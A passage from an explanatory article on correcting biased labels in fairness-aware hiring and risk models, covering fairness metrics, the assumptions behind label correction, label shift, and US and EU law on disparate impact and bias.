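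| Model | Extra people accepted in group B | Accuracy, recorded labels | Demographic parity gap | Predictive equality gap, recorded labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | None | 100% | 10 points | 0 | 95% |
| Correct repair | The 100 wrongly rejected people | 95% | 0 | 16.7 points | 100% |
| Wrong repair | 100 unqualified people | 95% | 0 | 16.7 points | 90% |

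No score computed on the recorded labels distinguishes the two corrected models. Favier and colleagues similarly argue that rebalancing the labels isn't enough for the hospital algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for need, because changing the wrong patients' labels can take the data even further from the truth. A blind review of 20 or 30 of the newly accepted people would easily distinguish the two models.

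Both corrected models also have a larger predictive equality gap than the uncorrected one, so a single repair can reduce the demographic parity gap while lowering accuracy and widening an error-rate gap. It helps to check which error rate changed. If managers denied positive labels to qualified people at random, a correct repair should raise the disadvantaged group's measured false positive rate. The measured equal opportunity gap remains reliable in that case, so an increase in it would be a bad sign.

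Accepting group B's 100 wrongly rejected people would raise its measured false positive rate by at most 16.7 points, because the group has 600 recorded negatives. A rise of 25 points would mean 150 more acceptances among those 600, and at least 50 of them would be mistakes.

Brown and Dai saw something similar in experiments on simulated data in *Label Bias, Label Shift* (2020). When the test labels had errors in both directions, favouring one group and harming the other, reweighted models could look unfair even though they were fair on the true labels. This happened whatever kind of label bias the training data had.

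A demographic parity gap of zero can be the wrong target if people are missing from the data. Favier and colleagues prove that when the missing people make one group look less qualified and the other group is unaffected, even the correct model will generally show a gap on the people who remain. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a strong profile, and 80 of each are qualified. Another 100 men and 100 women have a weak profile, and 20 of each are qualified. If the files of half the qualified women with each profile disappear, 60 women with the strong profile and 90 with the weak one remain. A model that accepts everyone with the strong profile will now accept 50% of the men and 40% of the women, and forcing these rates to be equal would overcorrect.

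### When the error rates converge but accuracy collapses

If accuracy falls by more than the share of labels that were flipped, the corrected model must be making new mistakes, even if the groups' error rates are now equal. The tester should therefore compare the model with a rule that accepts everyone or no one, and check whether the model still ranks people well within each group.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give two extreme examples of why measuring one gap between groups is never enough to judge a model. In both, half of each group is qualified. The first model accepts half of each group, so its demographic parity gap is zero, but its predictions are correct for everyone in one group and wrong for everyone in the other. The second accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. Its predictions are wrong for half of each group, so the groups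 have equal overall error rates.

### Whether the groups' true rates are equal

A smaller demographic parity gap is an improvement if the groups are equally qualified. If they are not, it may mean that the model has lost accuracy with no benefit. Many disputes about label correction are disagreements about whether the groups are equally qualified, which can't be determined from the recorded labels.

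*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes between a *construct space* and an *observed space*. The construct space contains the qualities that should determine a decision, such as an applicant's ability to do the job. The observed space contains the measurements used in their place, such as years of experience or a manager's verdict. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim about fairness requires an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

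One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the qualities they stand for, so people with similar records should receive similar decisions. Someone who believes this about the hiring files should not correct the labels, since doing so would treat equally good applicants differently.

The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space. Under this assumption, if women have fewer recorded acceptances, the measurement process must have produced the difference. A correction should then bring the groups' acceptance rates together, and a model that still accepts women at a lower rate reproduces the old discrimination.

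Friedler and colleagues show that each approach can discriminate when the other's assumption is true. If the groups really differ, a rule that equalises their results discriminates against the better-performing group. If the records exaggerate the difference, treating people strictly according to their records discriminates against the group whose performance the records understate. The records can exaggerate a real difference, so biased records don't imply that the groups are equal.

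The equality assumption can also be read as a claim about how decisions should be made. Someone may accept that two groups currently perform differently but think the decision should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but they need different evidence. A blind review of old applications can show whether the women were as qualified as the men, but not whether an employer ought to make allowances for their schooling. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a university that could judge applicants by their achievements at the time of admission or by the potential they were born with. These two definitions give different true labels, so the tester has to choose one before asking whether the labels in the data are wrong.

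Favier and colleagues use "we're all equal" for a different assumption, that men and women with the same features are equally likely to be qualified, and call equal overall rates "statistical parity". Their assumption allows overall rates to differ if, for example, more men than women have a relevant degree. A company can look for signs that the assumption holds by switching the recorded sex of each applicant and comparing the model's scores before and after. If it holds and label errors depend only on sex and the true label, the two sets of scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

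### Turning the disagreement into a number

Yeom and Tschantz propose a position between the two assumptions. They suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded gap between the groups is real:

$$\text{true gap} = \alpha \times \text{recorded gap}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the groups are equally qualified, and at $\alpha = 1$ the true gap is as large as the recorded one. A model passes their test if its demographic parity gap is no larger than $\alpha$ times the recorded gap. They call a larger gap *disparity amplification*, meaning that the model treats the groups more differently than their true qualifications justify.

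In the example with 200 applicants, the managers accepted 50% of the men and 35% of the women. If the men's labels are right and the managers accepted no unqualified women, each value of $\alpha$ implies a flip rate:

| $\alpha$ | True gap, and largest gap allowed | Women truly qualified | Implied flip rate | Best possible accuracy if the model must accept equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 100% |
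| 1/3 | 5 points | 45% | 22% | 97.5% |
| 2/3 | 10 points | 40% | 12.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 15 points | 35% | 0% | 92.5% |

The last column comes from a theorem by Yeom and Tschantz. If a model has to accept equal shares of both groups, its average accuracy across the groups, measured on the true labels, can be at most one minus half the true gap. So if a company wrongly assumes equality, the highest accuracy it can reach falls by at most a few points here, although a poor model may lose far more.

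Evidence about the flip rate can then help decide whether a corrected model passes. If a blind review put the flip rate at 20%, plus or minus 4 points, $\alpha$ would lie between about 0.26 and 0.56. A corrected model with a gap of 3 points would pass at any $\alpha$ in that range, and one with a gap of 10 points would fail at any of them. In between, the answer would depend on the true flip rate.

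The test measures only the size of the gap, so the wrong repair in the earlier example would pass it. Yeom and Tschantz would use such tests to prompt an investigation of a model, not as a training target, because forcing a model to pass treats the symptom instead of the cause. They also warn against relying on *predictive parity*, which requires that the people a model accepts be equally likely to have a positive recorded label whichever group they belong to, and that the same be true of the people it rejects. They prove that a model can satisfy this while accepting almost all of one group and almost none of the other.

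### The case against correcting

If the recorded difference is real, correcting the labels makes some accurate ones wrong. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where a model with equal results for men and women could be too inaccurate to use. The earlier massaging example and Wick and colleagues' COMPAS run with unequal groups both showed this kind of damage.

A correction may hurt the people it is meant to help. A loan can leave a borrower worse off if they cannot repay it, so approving more members of a disadvantaged group does not necessarily benefit them. In medical simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting caused more missed cases in the group in which the disease was more common.

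Equal acceptance at one stage can also hide unequal treatment at the next. Friedler and colleagues discuss an employer who deliberately interviews underqualified minority candidates. The interview figures look fair, but the employer then hires only white applicants. A company that uses its model to choose interviewees should therefore also measure the gap in job offers.

### The reply

Leaving the labels uncorrected assumes that the managers were right, so it is not a neutral choice. In the hospital case, a second set of measurements showed that a similar assumption was false and had disadvantaged patients.

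Wick and colleagues argue that in many settings there is no reason for race, gender or religion to affect whether someone is qualified. If so, a model that predicts different rates for different groups must be wrong about at least one of them, which leaves room to improve both fairness and accuracy. They accept that their conclusions don't apply where this assumption fails, and leave the person using the method to judge whether it holds. This concession is fair, but it means the argument can't persuade somebody who rejects the assumption.

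A more persuasive reply is to look at the individual corrections.

 Suppose a corrector proposes to change a rejected woman's label to yes, and the chance that she was qualified is $p$. The change makes the label more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half. Where the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, write $r$ for the harm of rejecting a qualified person and $a$ for the harm of accepting an unqualified one. Accepting her then does less expected harm than rejecting her if

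$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If wrongly rejecting someone is three times as bad as wrongly accepting someone, changing a rejection to an acceptance is justified when the person's probability of being qualified, $p$, is above 25%. For a loan that could ruin the borrower, wrongly accepting someone might be three times as bad, which would raise the threshold to 75%. Reviewers can estimate the average $p$ from a random sample of the proposed changes without agreeing on whether the groups are equal overall. If 40% of the women in the sample were qualified, the correction adds more wrong labels than it removes, but an employer might still prefer the extra acceptances.

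### Biased records and an unequal world

"The bias persists" can mean either that the records are still inaccurate or that they accurately describe a world that is still unfair.

Courts in some American states use models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The training label is usually a new arrest or conviction, but Yeom and Tschantz argue that what matters for sentencing is whether the person reoffends, caught or not. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants reoffend, and the police catch three quarters of the Black reoffenders but only half of the white ones. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. If policing stays the same, a model that predicts those rates will forecast arrests accurately, so testing it against new arrest records would not reveal that its forecasts of reoffending are biased.

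Better records of reoffending would fix that model, but they might still reflect discrimination. If employers refuse to hire Black defendants after their release, and unemployment leads some of them to reoffend, their true reoffending rate may be higher. The forecast would then be correct, and the unfairness would lie in what caused the outcome. Changing these people's labels to show what might have happened in a fairer world would not lower their actual risk, so predictions based on the changed labels would be less accurate even when tested against perfect reoffending records.

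The hiring company could have the same problem. If it judges sales staff by revenue and some customers avoid buying from women, its sales figures can be accurate and still understate how good the women are at selling. Before correcting anything, the company has to decide whether it wants to predict revenue or skill.

The true rates or the bias may also change after training, and Brown and Dai distinguish the two. If the share of women with a recorded yes falls from 40% to 32%, the share who are qualified may have dropped from 50% to 40%, with managers still rejecting 20% of qualified women. Or half of the women may still be qualified, while the flip rate has risen from 20% to 36%. New biased labels look the same in both cases, so the company would need to repeat its blind review to tell which change occurred.

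Brown and Dai tested an ordinary logistic regression and several fairness methods under such changes. They used simulated applicants with a single score, and census data with race as the sensitive attribute. They made the groups' true rates equal in training and flipped between 5% and 25% of the relevant labels in the simulated data, and up to 40% in the census data. Most combinations of method and evaluation score were robust. The exceptions were reweighting, when the test labels had errors in both directions, and calibrated equalized odds, whose results depended heavily on whether the training labels had errors in one direction or both, but much less on the number of errors. These results are somewhat reassuring about moderate changes, but the flips were random within each group. A manager who starts to penalise career breaks would be a harder case because the resulting errors would not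 be random.

### The legal position

In the United States, a practice has a *disparate impact* if it disadvantages a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 contain the four-fifths rule, a rough check on whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's. The managers' rates of 35% and 50% have a ratio of 0.70, so they fail. Because the rule uses the ratio of the rates, a 10-point gap passes at 40% and 50% but fails at 10% and 20%. Failing does not by itself make a practice illegal, since an employer may be able to justify it as a business necessity.

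Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. An employer should check the current status of the guidelines before relying on the 80% figure.

American law also limits what an employer can do about a gap. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex and certain other characteristics. The provision does not mention training labels, so whether it covers label correction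 is open to argument. But correcting labels may be similar in effect to using different cut-offs. Favier and colleagues note that when label errors depend only on group and true label, converting a model's biased scores into fair ones has the same effect on decisions as giving each group its own cut-off. An employer would therefore need legal advice before correcting labels by group.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The requirement therefore covers biased labels in the test data as well as in the training data.

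These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments also let developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, more freely to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a company often can't calculate the gaps between groups.
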